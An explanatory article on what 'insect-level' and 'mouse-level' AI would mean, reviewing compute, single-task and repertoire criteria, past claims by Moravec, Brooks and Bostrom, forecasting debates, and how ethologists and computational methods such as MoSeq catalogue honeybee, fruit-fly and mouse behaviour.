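# Insect-level and mouse-level AI: what would count, and when it might be reached

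## What do "insect-level" and "mouse-level" AI mean?

Insect-level AI and mouse-level AI are machines that match an insect or a mouse. Researchers have used animals as milestones for machines since at least the 1980s, usually with insects first, then mice, then humans, but they have never agreed on exactly what a machine must match. Some mean the speed of the computer. Others mean a single skill, such as recognising flowers or learning a maze. Still others mean an artificial animal that could do everything the living one does in its usual surroundings. Whether any machine has reached insect level depends mostly on which meaning is used.

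Under the **compute criterion**, a machine reaches an animal's level when it performs as many operations per second as researchers estimate for the animal's brain, even if it can do nothing that the animal does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this criterion when he wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that the personal computers of 1999 "matched insect nervous systems". He estimated this by working out how many instructions a computer needs to imitate the retina and scaling up by the weight of nervous tissue.

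Under the **single-task criterion**, a machine reaches the level when it performs as well as the animal on one chosen task. A laboratory can measure this, but the result depends largely on which task is chosen.

The **repertoire criterion** is much more demanding. An animal's behavioural repertoire is all the kinds of behaviour that members of its species perform, and the machine has to match the animal in all of them, in the real world. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed a similar standard, the "embodied Turing test". In the original Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. The behaviour required therefore depends on the species, such as building dams for a beaver or jumping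 through trees for a squirrel. A simulated animal can pass this test but can't meet the repertoire criterion, which requires the machine to act in the real world.

The honeybee shows how much the three criteria can differ. By Moravec's estimate, ordinary computers met the compute criterion for insects more than 25 years ago. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004, bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then had to choose which of four other pictures showed the same kind of thing: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Image-recognition programs reach broadly similar accuracy on comparable tests, so a computer running one also meets the single-task criterion.

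The image program cannot fly, find a patch of clover in a crosswind or get home afterwards. It also cannot direct bees to the clover, as a foraging bee does with the waggle dance, a pattern of movement that encodes where the food is. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024), a review of how animals learn, describes two more abilities that the program lacks. Bees show some grasp of number and can work out how to pull a string to bring food closer.

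Writing a program for each of these skills and installing them all in one small flying robot might not produce an artificial bee. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* compares this approach to early machine vision. For decades, researchers split seeing into sub-problems (finding edges, inferring shape from shading, estimating motion) and solved them separately, but combining the solutions never produced a machine that could see reliably. The essay predicts the same disappointment for agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals over long periods without supervision. A foraging bee has to weigh the flower in front of it against the weather and the distance home, and a collection of separate skills does not settle which one to use when. The argument rests on an analogy, and machine vision did eventually succeed by other methods, so it is a reason to doubt this way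 of building an artificial bee but does not rule out others.

### The animals

The three species discussed most often differ greatly in size. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* weighs about a milligram, lives for a month or two, and has roughly 140,000 neurons in its brain. It follows the smell of fermenting fruit, feeds, grooms and sleeps. Males chase females and sing to them by vibrating a wing, and females choose where to lay their eggs.

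A worker honeybee weighs around a tenth of a gram and has about a million neurons. In summer she lives for about six weeks. She first works inside the hive, cleaning cells, feeding larvae and building comb, and then forages outside, flying up to several kilometres for nectar and pollen.

A house mouse weighs about 20 grams and can live two or three years in captivity, though usually far less in the wild. Its brain has an estimated 70 million neurons, according to Mathis. Mice are active mainly at night. They leave the nest to forage, keep close to walls, watch for predators, build nests and nurse their young.

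Mice also learn quickly when the task suits them. In a labyrinth experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, which Mathis describes, mice made up to 2,000 decisions an hour and, after exploring freely, learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries. That is roughly a thousand times faster than they learn the two-choice tasks that laboratories usually give rodents. In other work, mice practised visiting four goals in a repeating order on a small grid. When experimenters moved the goals, the mice used the pattern they already knew to make correct inferences on the first trial. This matters when applying the single-task criterion to a mouse, because the same animal can look slow or brilliant depending on the task.

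A mouse has about 70 times as many neurons as a honeybee and about 500 times as many as a fruit fly. "Insect-level" therefore covers a wide range, and a machine that matched a fly might still be far from matching a bee.

### Why forecasters care

Much of the interest comes from a picture of progress as a ladder, with insects on a low rung, mice further up and humans near the top. Moravec drew it in most detail. Nature built intelligence in small steps, through a chain of creatures each of which could survive, and he expected engineers to do the same as computers grew faster, with the history of vertebrate brains as their guide. He sorted future robots into generations by computing power, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

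| Robot | Computing power | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizardlike | 5,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, but only in situations its program covers |
| Mouselike | 100,000 MIPS | Adapt, by repeating what earned a positive signal and avoiding what earned a negative one |
| Monkeylike | 5 million MIPS | Learn very quickly, by rehearsing actions in a simulation of the world |

Hans Moravec put the human brain at almost 100 million MIPS. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, he predicted lizard-like robots by 2010 and a machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. If this progression through animal levels is sound, a forecaster who sees a mouselike robot knows roughly how much progress remains before human-level AI.

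Moravec's animal levels are less exact than his figures suggest. He allowed 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain and twice that for a "mouselike" robot, although a mouse has a smaller brain than a rat, so the animal names work better as descriptions of a style of learning than as measurements of a species. His predicted dates were also inaccurate. Ordinary processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the robot he expected, which would vacuum, dust, make deliveries and take out the rubbish, did not arrive. Almost forty years after Moravec first wrote about such things, The Transmitter still listed cleaning a house among the jobs for which nobody knew how to build an autonomous system. Computing power arrived on time without the expected behaviour, which is a serious problem for the compute criterion.

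Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has a different reason for paying attention to the lower levels. Scott Alexander described Yudkowsky's argument in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. By almost any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution it took, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein, though people tend to picture the two as about equal. So if AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day, with very little warning from the decades of steady progress before.

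Alexander found this convincing at first and then less so. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI progress, had found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and that progress through the human range took similarly long in other fields. One explanation he considered was that the human range really is wide. He tried to check this with the encephalization quotient, a measure that relates brain size to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The result depends on whether the scores are divided or subtracted. The step from mouse to chimp is bigger as a ratio (fivefold, against threefold from chimp to human), but the step from chimp to human is bigger as a difference (5 points, against 2). Alexander also pointed out that mice cannot play chess, which makes it unclear what "mouse level" would mean for a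 chess program.

Yudkowsky's argument does not put mouse level close to human level, and Alexander's illustration has twenty years between them. Putting them close together requires a further claim, that an artificial mouse mind could be scaled up into a human one. The argument for this claim is that a mouse's brain has a similar architecture to a human's and is mainly smaller, and that both animals learn by predicting what they will sense next and correcting their errors. On this view, whoever built a working mouse mind could enlarge it, much as companies enlarge a language model while keeping its design.

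Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error from rewards), holds a related view. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top. Patel objected with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps that no one could work out alone, and people learn them by imitating their elders, who learned them the same way. On that account, a good part of human ability comes from accumulated culture, which a bigger mouse would not have. Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but still thought such imitation was a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning.

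The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight culture and language deserve, and nobody has built the artificial mouse that might help settle the question. Alexander offered one argument in favour of scaling. If evolution made humans vastly more intelligent than other animals in a short time, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He added that AI progress up to then had looked nothing like this, since each better chess engine or self-driving car took a great deal of work.

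The scaling claim applies only to a machine that works like a mouse on the inside. A robot could in principle meet the repertoire criterion with separate programs engineered for foraging, nesting and escape, but there would be no particular reason to expect a larger version of it to think like a person.

### Machines that skipped the mouse

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, do not fit easily on the ladder. They have passed many tests designed for humans without ever being able to do what a mouse does. Patel told Sutton that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level of mathematics that almost no animal can approach, but lacked continual learning. He believed that all mammals have this ability to keep learning from experience while acting.

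The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy traces the difference to how the models are made. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he said that the field is building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because developers train the models to imitate what people have put on the internet, whereas evolution produced animals. The models start from a different point in the space of possible minds. If he is right, a system can reach human level at much intellectual work before any system reaches mouse level, and forecasters cannot use progress towards one to predict progress towards the other. Robots that have to find their own way around a kitchen may still reach insect, mouse and human level in that order.

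The usual explanation for this lopsided progress is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are complicated. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard to us because we have not had time to get good at it. On this view, a mouse already has most of the difficult abilities. Moravec's ladder was for robots, and his paradox implies that programs without bodies would pass plenty of human tests before any robot behaved like a mouse.

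Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks Moravec's paradox is folklore. His January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, and the remaining tasks make it look as though whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which believers in the paradox class as hard for machines.

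His criticism is strong against the paradox as a general law, but less so against the narrower observation that programs mastered chess long before robots could forage, which holds however one samples the other tasks. The criticism matters most here for forecasting, since people often cite the paradox as a reason to expect slow progress in robotics. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. AI as Normal Technology warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come with as little notice.

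## What became of earlier claims that machines had reached insect level?

Researchers have thought several times that machines had reached insect level. Moravec thought so in 1988, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that machines had reached that level in the 1970s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks spent several years trying to build robots that would. None of these machines came close to an insect by the repertoire criterion. The claims rested on computing power, on one or two behaviours, or on very little.

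### Moravec's laboratory computers

Moravec had been comparing computers with nervous systems for a decade before *Mind Children*. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and thought electronics could close the gap in ten years. By the time of *Mind Children*, he had graphed the computing power of various animals' brains and found that laboratory computers roughly matched the nervous systems of insects. He also called the behaviour of existing robots "insectlike", and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

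The graph is evidence for a claim about computing power. For the claim about behaviour he offered little, but his 2000 essay gives a better idea of what he had in mind. Moravec there matches famous robots to living things:

- Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" that circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then went in to recharge. Moravec compared them to bacteria.
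- The "Beast", built at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1960s, cruised corridors and plugged itself into wall sockets. He compared it to a *Paramecium*, a single-celled hunter of bacteria.
- By 1980 the Stanford Cart could cross an obstacle course using cameras, at a rate of 30 metres in five hours. He called this sluglike.
- Robots of the early 1990s mapped corridors as they drove, on processors of about 10 MIPS. He put these level with the tiniest fish or "middling insects".

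By this later account the insect-like robots arrived a few years after *Mind Children* had announced them.

Factory robots resembled insects in how they failed. A 10 MIPS machine could follow a few chosen landmarks on each stretch of its route, and a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor was enough to confuse it. Moravec likened this to ants, which can get stuck on a scent trail that closes into a circle, and to moths trapped by streetlights. The likeness is real, but it is poor evidence that the robots had an insect's abilities, because ants also dig, carry food and tend larvae, while the factory robot only followed its route.

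The 1978 forecast also fared badly. In 2000 Moravec again estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the human brain, even though he was now comparing it with personal computers hundreds of times faster than the research machines of the 1970s. The gap remained the same because his estimate of the brain's computing power had grown about as fast as the computers had.

### Brooks's robot insects

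Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the comparison with insects more seriously than anyone else in this history. From the mid-1980s he argued that AI researchers were wrong to start with chess and logic, and that they should build robotic insects first and work up from there. He gave the same evolutionary reason that Moravec used to explain his paradox.

Most robots of the period read their sensors, built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was often so slow that the surroundings had changed before the robot moved. Brooks replaced this sequence with what he called the subsumption architecture, a stack of layers that all run at once. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one simple behaviour. On an early robot, the bottom layer kept the machine from bumping into things, the next made it wander,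 and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer can take control by replacing a lower layer's inputs or blocking its outputs. If the higher layer fails, the lower one keeps working, so a robot that can no longer head for distant places can still avoid obstacles.

The best-known result was Genghis, a six-legged walker that Brooks described in 1989. It weighed about a kilogram and had two motors on each leg, one to lift it and one to swing it. Small routines produced its walk, and no part of the program contained a plan for it. One routine swung a leg forward whenever that leg was in the air. Another added up the positions of all the legs and moved them back slightly to compensate, which pushed the body forward. A third lifted the legs in turn. Brooks then added more layers that helped the robot cross rough ground and feel for obstacles with whiskers. The last layer made Genghis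 stand still until its infrared sensors detected a warm body, then walk after it.

This was much better evidence than a graph, because it came from a physical robot on a real floor. But it covered only a small part of what an insect does. The robot walked and avoided obstacles, while a cockroach also finds food, mates, grooms, and squeezes into cracks when a light comes on. Brooks seems to have claimed only that his robots showed important parts of insect intelligence or fell just short of it, and to have compared them with insects mainly on walking and avoiding obstacles.

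In 1993 Brooks's group began work on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and arms, although no robot had yet matched an insect. Cog never developed anything like human intelligence, and the project ended about ten years later. The layered approach did well in a simpler product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which ran on simple behaviours of the same general kind. iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded in 1990, launched it in 2002. A common explanation for why the method went no further is that the layers interfere with one another, and a designer who adds each one by hand eventually can no longer predict what the combination will do.

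### Bostrom and the computers of the 1970s

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) mainly tried to estimate when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second for the human brain. He treated this as close to an upper limit, and used Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴, as a lower figure.

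On either figure, early AI programs ran on hopelessly weak machines. Bostrom added that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of insects, and that they "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". He did not say which program did this, which insect it matched or what it could do. His argument doesn't depend on the remark. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* he made the same point about hardware by calling that of the 1960s and 1970s "pitifully inadequate".

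The part about hardware can at least be checked. In Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, one neuron is worth about 1,000 instructions per second. Bostrom's upper estimate works out at about 2.5 million operations per neuron. Applying both rates to the animals gives these figures, in operations per second:

| Animal | Neurons | At Moravec's rate | At Bostrom's upper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
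| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 140 million | 350 billion |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 1 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Mouse | 70 million | 70 billion | 175 trillion |

The numbers are rough. Both men were estimating the human brain, and Moravec meant his rate for efficient programs that imitate whole groups of a thousand neurons. He also thought that insect nervous systems seemed hardwired from birth, which is hard to reconcile with the bees that learned to sort pictures in a maze.

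Even so, the table suggests that the 1970s were too early. The computers available to AI researchers then ran at about one million instructions per second, enough for 1,000 neurons at Moravec's rate. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1985) gave slugs and worms 1,000 neurons and the smartest insects a million. The fastest supercomputers of the late 1970s had just about enough computing power for a fruit fly. At Bostrom's upper rate, even the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 trillion operations per second, was too slow for a honeybee. So computers could have reached insect level at any time from the 1970s to the late 1990s or later, depending on the insect and the rate.

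Bostrom's forecasts about hardware were much more accurate than his remark about insects. He expected the best supercomputers to reach his lower figure for the human brain between 2004 and 2008, and his upper one between about 2015 and 2024. They passed the lower figure in 2005 and the upper one by 2018. On software, he was right that neural networks would benefit from faster machines, but he thought backpropagation, the standard method of training them, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

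### The dated forecasts

Moravec also predicted when machines would match certain animals, and his dates slipped. In an essay of the early 1990s he compared the best robots to the simpler invertebrates, and said that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible. By 2000 research robots did have about 1,000 MIPS, but he called that "guppylike" and moved the lizard-like robot to 2010, which also proved too early.

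The mouselike robot was to come next. Lizard-like robots were due in 2010 and human-level ones in 2040, so it would arrive in about 2020 if Moravec's four generations were evenly spaced. He expected it to learn from positive and negative signals. Its programs would contain alternatives for every step of a job, such as gripping an object from above or from below. Separate "conditioning modules" would send a positive signal when the robot worked fast or kept its batteries charged, and a negative one when it broke or hit something.

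Desktop processors passed the necessary 100,000 MIPS in the early 2010s. By 2020 researchers had used rewards of this sort to train laboratory robots to walk and grasp objects, but nobody sold a general-purpose robot that learned household jobs that way. Such a robot would have fitted Moravec's description of mouselike learning but could still have fallen far short of the repertoire criterion, because he did not require it to build a nest or evade a cat.

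In 2000, Moravec predicted a small robot vacuum cleaner, low enough to fit under some furniture, that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Such machines are now ordinary household goods, but the more versatile household robots he expected next did not follow by 2010. The vacuum cleaner forecast's success probably owes something to its specificity. It described a product and what it would do, so anyone could later check it, while the term "lizardlike" left much more room for argument.

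Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, popularized the compute criterion with a chart of how much computing power $1,000 buys over time. The chart marks the levels of insect, mouse and human brains. The general trend has continued, and a home computer with a good graphics card now exceeds both of the honeybee figures in the table above. But the chart forecasts the price of computation, so we can learn little from its success or failure about whether machines meet the other two criteria.

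### The 2021 exchange

Claims that machines had reached insect level returned with deep learning. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built an influential model of when transformative AI might arrive, compared DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft with a honeybee. She thought they used about the same amount of computation and seemed about equally impressive. Others used such comparisons to argue that human-level AI was near. They reasoned that if insect-level intelligence appeared at about the time computers reached insect-level power, human-level intelligence might appear when computers reached human-level power, which could be soon.

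Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, criticised this argument in the comments on Kokotajlo (2021), *Taboo "Outside View"*, which asked people to stop using the phrase "outside view". The phrase originally meant estimating how likely something is from how often similar things have happened, while ignoring the details of the case. Kokotajlo thought that people now applied it to almost anything, including deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange ideas, and that these gained undeserved credibility from the evidence for the original method. Garfinkel defended the phrase and gave the insect claims as an example of where it was useful.

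Garfinkel had two objections to the argument from insects. First, it could go wrong in many places, because nobody had said precisely what insect-level intelligence was or how to compare a program's behaviour with an insect's. Second, clever people had already formed the same impression that machines had reached insect level. He cited Moravec, Brooks and Bostrom, and thought that anyone who knew about their claims should have been slower to trust the new ones.

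Another commenter doubted that the old claims were serious enough to count. Bostrom's line read like a quip, and "insect-level" often just meant "pretty dumb". The neural networks and genetic algorithms that Bostrom's paper discussed could not have matched an insect in the 1970s, since they need a lot of training. Moravec sometimes used the phrase for particular behaviours, such as following a scent trail or flying towards a light. The commenter did not think a proper comparison would have found insect-level robotics in the 1990s, or even in 2021. At most, the evidence seemed compatible with insect-level robotics in simulation.

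Garfinkel agreed that Bostrom might have been joking, but said that Moravec did not seem to be and that Brooks clearly meant his comparison seriously. He also said that the old cases would matter less as people did more careful work, and he welcomed a recent study of bee vision as a step in that direction. The other commenter conceded in return that their own belief that simulated robots were on a par with insects came from "very fuzzy evaluations" of how each moved, and from a passing knowledge of insects based on videos and a few book chapters. They thought it fair to group that belief with Brooks's.

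By the end, the two agreed that a loose impression of insect-level ability was weak evidence and that a careful comparison would be stronger. They differed mainly over how many of the earlier claims were real attempts at such a comparison.

### How much the record counts against a new claim

Three main cases are too few to give a failure rate, and two of them are not independent, because Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec. In the third, Brooks may never have said that his robots had fully reached insect level. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, proposed that past cases cannot support a statistical forecast if the new case differs from them more than they differ from each other. The comparison is then only an analogy. A claim based on tests of a modern robot would have little in common with Moravec's graph or Bostrom's aside, so by this rule comparing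 it with them would be only an analogy.

Well-informed people have called machines insect-level when they plainly weren't. Those machines had a tiny fraction of today's computing power, and the people making the claims hadn't studied insects very closely. A bare statement that a new system has reached insect level is therefore very weak evidence, whoever makes it. So is a claim based on computing power, because the estimates for a single insect differ by a factor of more than two thousand.

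A claim deserves a different response if it names the species, lists the behaviours and reports how the machine did on each one in the real world. None of the earlier claims did this. Brooks came nearest, but his comparison's main problem was that it covered so few behaviours, which was clear from his description of the robot. For a new claim of this kind, the test results would be far better evidence than anything that happened in 1988.

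The record most damages the argument Garfinkel criticised, which requires insect-level computing power and insect-level intelligence to have arrived together. The date for computing power is uncertain by decades and there is no agreed test for insect-level intelligence, so almost any year could look like a match. Moravec found a match in 1988 and Bostrom found one in the 1970s.

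## How are an animal's behaviours listed and counted?

Applying the repertoire criterion requires first listing what the animal does. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, do this with an **ethogram**, a catalogue of a species' behaviours that gives each one a definition an observer can apply. The entries are useful for comparing an animal with a machine, but the number of entries is much less useful because it depends heavily on who wrote the list and why.

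### How to write an ethogram

An ethologist starts by watching the animals, usually on video, and naming each recurring action. Ideally the name describes the movement and leaves out its purpose, which is often a guess. "Head forward" is a better name for a posture than "threat", because the same posture may also occur in courtship. The ethologist then defines each action precisely enough for someone else to recognise it.

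*About Ethograms*, from the Stanford Department of Comparative Medicine, explains that experimenters usually want the list to be exclusive and exhaustive. On an exclusive list, every action fits only one category, so an observer never records a mouse as doing two things at once. This often means defining a behaviour by what it is not. For example, a mouse sitting still and alert has nearly the same posture as a sleeping one, so the definitions have to distinguish them.

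An exhaustive list has a category for everything the animal does. The easy way to make a list exhaustive is to add a category for leftovers. For example, the index in *Abnormal Behaviors*, a page of the Stanford mouse ethogram, includes "Unknown Behavior" and "Unknown in Nest". These entries let an observer score every second of a recording, but nobody could build a machine to match them.

How behaviours are defined can change how many are counted. A worker honeybee with her head deep in a comb cell may be asleep, or she may be using her flight muscles to warm the brood nearby. She looks motionless from outside in both cases. *Slumber in a cell* distinguished the two by breathing and temperature. A sleeping bee breathes in bursts, while a heating bee breathes continuously and has a relatively hot thorax. An observer who could see neither sign might count the two behaviours as one.

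The last step is to check that observers agree. Two people score the same recording separately and compare results. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when an animal spends most of its time on one thing. Suppose two observers score 1,000 short clips of a mouse, each calls it inactive in 80% of them, and they agree on 900 clips. If they had guessed at those rates, they would still have agreed about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

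κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the value is low, the ethologist usually rewrites the definitions. A high value shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but the categories may still divide the behaviour in an unhelpful way.

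### Sample entries for a bee and a mouse

The table below gives shortened entries for a honeybee worker and a house mouse, grouped by purpose. The bee definitions of foraging and care of young follow *The gut microbiome is associated with behavioural task in honey bees*, and many of the mouse entries come from the Stanford ethogram.

| Function | Honeybee worker | House mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Leaves the hive or returns to it, often with pollen | Eats, or picks up food and carries it |
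| Navigation | Flies loops around the hive in different directions on her first trips | Searches, turns towards an object, approaches and investigates it |
| Nest building | Shapes wax into comb cells | Carries material to the nest, frays it, pulls it in and fluffs it |
| Grooming | Cleans herself, or removes debris from another bee with her mouthparts | Washes its face, then licks its body from head towards tail |
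| Escape | Struggles free of a crab spider on a flower | Flees or freezes |
| Courtship | None, since workers do not mate | A male pursues a female and mounts her |
| Care of young | Puts her head or whole body into a cell that holds an egg or larva | A mother nurses her pups and carries stray ones back to the nest |
| Social signalling | Performs the waggle dance on the comb | Rattles its tail, or turns its side to an opponent |
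| Learning | Returns to the flower colours that gave nectar | Makes fewer wrong turns on the way to water |

Learning does not fit well in a list of behaviours. An observer can see a mouse turn left, but can only tell that it has learned to do so by comparing the turn with earlier ones. A catalogue made from short clips could therefore describe every movement an animal has learned without recording that the animal learned it.

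Some of the other entries are less certain than they look. A bee that leaves the hive may be foraging or making an orientation flight to learn where the hive is. *The gut microbiome is associated with behavioural task in honey bees* also recorded "food processing" whenever a worker had her head in a cell of pollen or honey, and noted that this and nursing could be parts of a single task, since a nurse has to collect food before she can feed a larva.

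Much of a worker bee's behaviour also happens inside comb cells, hidden from view. For *Honey bee behaviours within the hive*, Siefert, Buling and Grünewald (2021) cut cells open lengthways and filmed into them from the side, with a camera in the middle of a colony. They recorded workers remodelling comb with wax and old nest material, storing pollen and nectar, and tending the brood. Earlier descriptions had relied mainly on text and line drawings.

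### Why the totals differ so much

A **repertoire size** is the number of kinds of behaviour that an observer counts for an animal or a species. The simplest way to measure it is to list the categories in advance and tick off those that appear. Cini, Bordoni and colleagues (2020), in *Increased immunocompetence and network centrality of allogroomer workers*, counted how many tasks each honeybee performed at least once. To test whether workers that groom other bees (allogroomers) did fewer other jobs, they compared 53 of them with 62 workers of the same age that did not groom others, and found no difference in repertoire size.

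Their list had eight categories: brood care, social interaction, self-grooming, allogrooming, external activity, walking, inactivity and "other activities". No bee could score more than eight. This was fine for comparing bees scored on the same list, but it doesn't show how many behaviours a honeybee has, because everything she does outside the hive, from finding a flower to landing on it in the wind, would count as one.

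Lists of mouse behaviours differ in the same way. The Stanford Department of Comparative Medicine's *Maintenance Behaviors* divides nesting into eight actions: digging, push-digging, shovelling, carrying, fraying, sorting, pulling in and fluffing. Its *Ethogram Comparison* compares several mouse catalogues, some of which have far fewer nesting entries. Some have a single entry for grooming, while others also list washing, shaking the fur or cleaning the claws. The number of behaviours listed for a mouse differs by a dozen depending on the catalogue.

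There is no rule for how finely to divide an animal's behaviour. The Stanford Department of Comparative Medicine describes self-grooming as a fixed sequence of actions, so the whole sequence could count as one behaviour, or each action could count as its own. A mouse may also groom another mouse, or groom itself after mating, with much the same movements. An ethologist interested in movement would probably count these as one behaviour, while one interested in social life would count them separately.

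The way behaviours are counted matters most when comparing species. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* repeats a claim from earlier research that mammals' behavioural repertoires are not much bigger than insects', even though a large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's. If that is right, some insects will have higher counts than some mammals. There is good reason to expect this, since a worker bee builds comb, heats brood and performs the waggle dance, while a grazing mammal may do nothing comparable.

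An insect's list of behaviours may be longer than a mammal's because an entomologist counted each leg movement separately, while a zoologist recorded all grooming as one behaviour. Unless both observers followed the same rules, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the animals.

Even a fair count gives every entry the same weight. A bee extending her tongue into honey adds one to the total, and so does a mouse investigating an unfamiliar object, which may involve smell, touch, caution and memory. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* suggests that extra neurons may provide finer perception, greater precision and more storage, without necessarily adding new kinds of behaviour. Bigger bodies may also need more neurons just to control their muscles, although body size does not explain all the variation in brain size. A mouse could therefore have about as many entries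 as a bee, even if each one is much harder for an AI to match.

### Letting a computer divide the behaviour

One response to these disagreements is to let a computer find the categories. Researchers in **computational ethology** record animals at high speed and use statistical methods to find recurring movements. Many current systems start with pose tracking, in which a neural network such as DeepLabCut marks the position of the nose, paws and other body points in each frame. Others analyse the whole image.

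An influential example of the whole-image approach is Berman, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies*. They filmed 59 male and 51 female flies, one at a time, for an hour each at 100 frames a second. They then processed about 40 million frames in several steps:

1. They cut the fly out of each frame, then rotated and centred it so that every image faced the same way.
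2. They summarised each image with 50 numbers, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which the images vary. These 50 numbers captured about 93% of the variation in posture.
3. They measured how strongly each number was oscillating at 25 different frequencies, from 1 to 50 cycles a second. This gave 1,250 values for every moment and described how the fly was moving as well as its posture.
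4. They placed the moments on a two-dimensional map, using a method called t-SNE that puts similar movements close together.
5. They smoothed the map into a landscape, with peaks where many moments clustered, and drew a boundary around each peak.

The result was 122 regions. The researchers watched the matching video and found that each region corresponded to a recognisable action, such as running, cleaning the front legs or extending the mouthparts. The regions were also much the same from fly to fly. More than 50 of the 59 males visited 104 of them, and the other 18 regions accounted for less than 3% of all activity.

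Using a computer removed some human judgement but left open how finely to divide behaviour. The map separated several running gaits that an observer might list under one name. The researchers also chose how much to smooth the map, and heavier smoothing would generally merge neighbouring peaks and lower the count. The flies performed these repeated actions only about half the time. The rest of their movement passed quickly between peaks, and the 122 regions do not describe it well.

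A widely used method for mice is MoSeq (Motion Sequencing), which Wiltschko and colleagues introduced in 2015. A depth camera above the arena records the mouse's three-dimensional shape. Software centres the mouse in the frame, aligns it along its nose-to-tail axis and reduces each image to a few numbers. It then divides the recording into "syllables", brief movements that typically last less than a second.

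*Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior* explains that MoSeq fits a model with two parts. One describes each syllable as a pattern in which the next pose follows from the previous ones. The other gives the probability that one syllable will follow another. Fitting the model involves searching for the syllables, and the boundaries between them, that best account for the recording. *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology* compares the rules for moving between syllables to a grammar, and notes that researchers do not fix the number of syllables in advance.

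Researchers decide which movement "syllables" to keep. In 2025, *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, a study of how mouse brains select actions, reported 89 syllables but analysed only the 62 that appeared at least five times in every session. *Thyroid hormone remodels cortex to coordinate body-wide metabolism and exploration* kept only syllables that made up more than 1% of all occurrences, which left 47. These cutoffs make sense for studies that need many examples of each movement, but they are a serious problem for a list of everything a mouse does, because they exclude rare behaviours. A leap away from a cat would have to make up more than 1% of all movements to stay in the second list.

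These totals can't be used to rank the animals' repertoires, because the behaviours were counted in different ways. The fruit fly's 122 behaviours came from video that showed its legs and wings moving, the mouse's 62 from video that showed only the top two-thirds of its body, and the honeybee's eight from a short list written in advance.

### What the automatic methods miss

MoSeq works only from the changing shape of a mouse's body, so it can list the mouse's movements in detail without identifying what any of them achieves. A mouse may run to reach water or to escape a cat, and overhead video may yield nearly the same syllable both times. Information about the surroundings would help, since an observer who can see the cat can tell an escape from a trip to the water.

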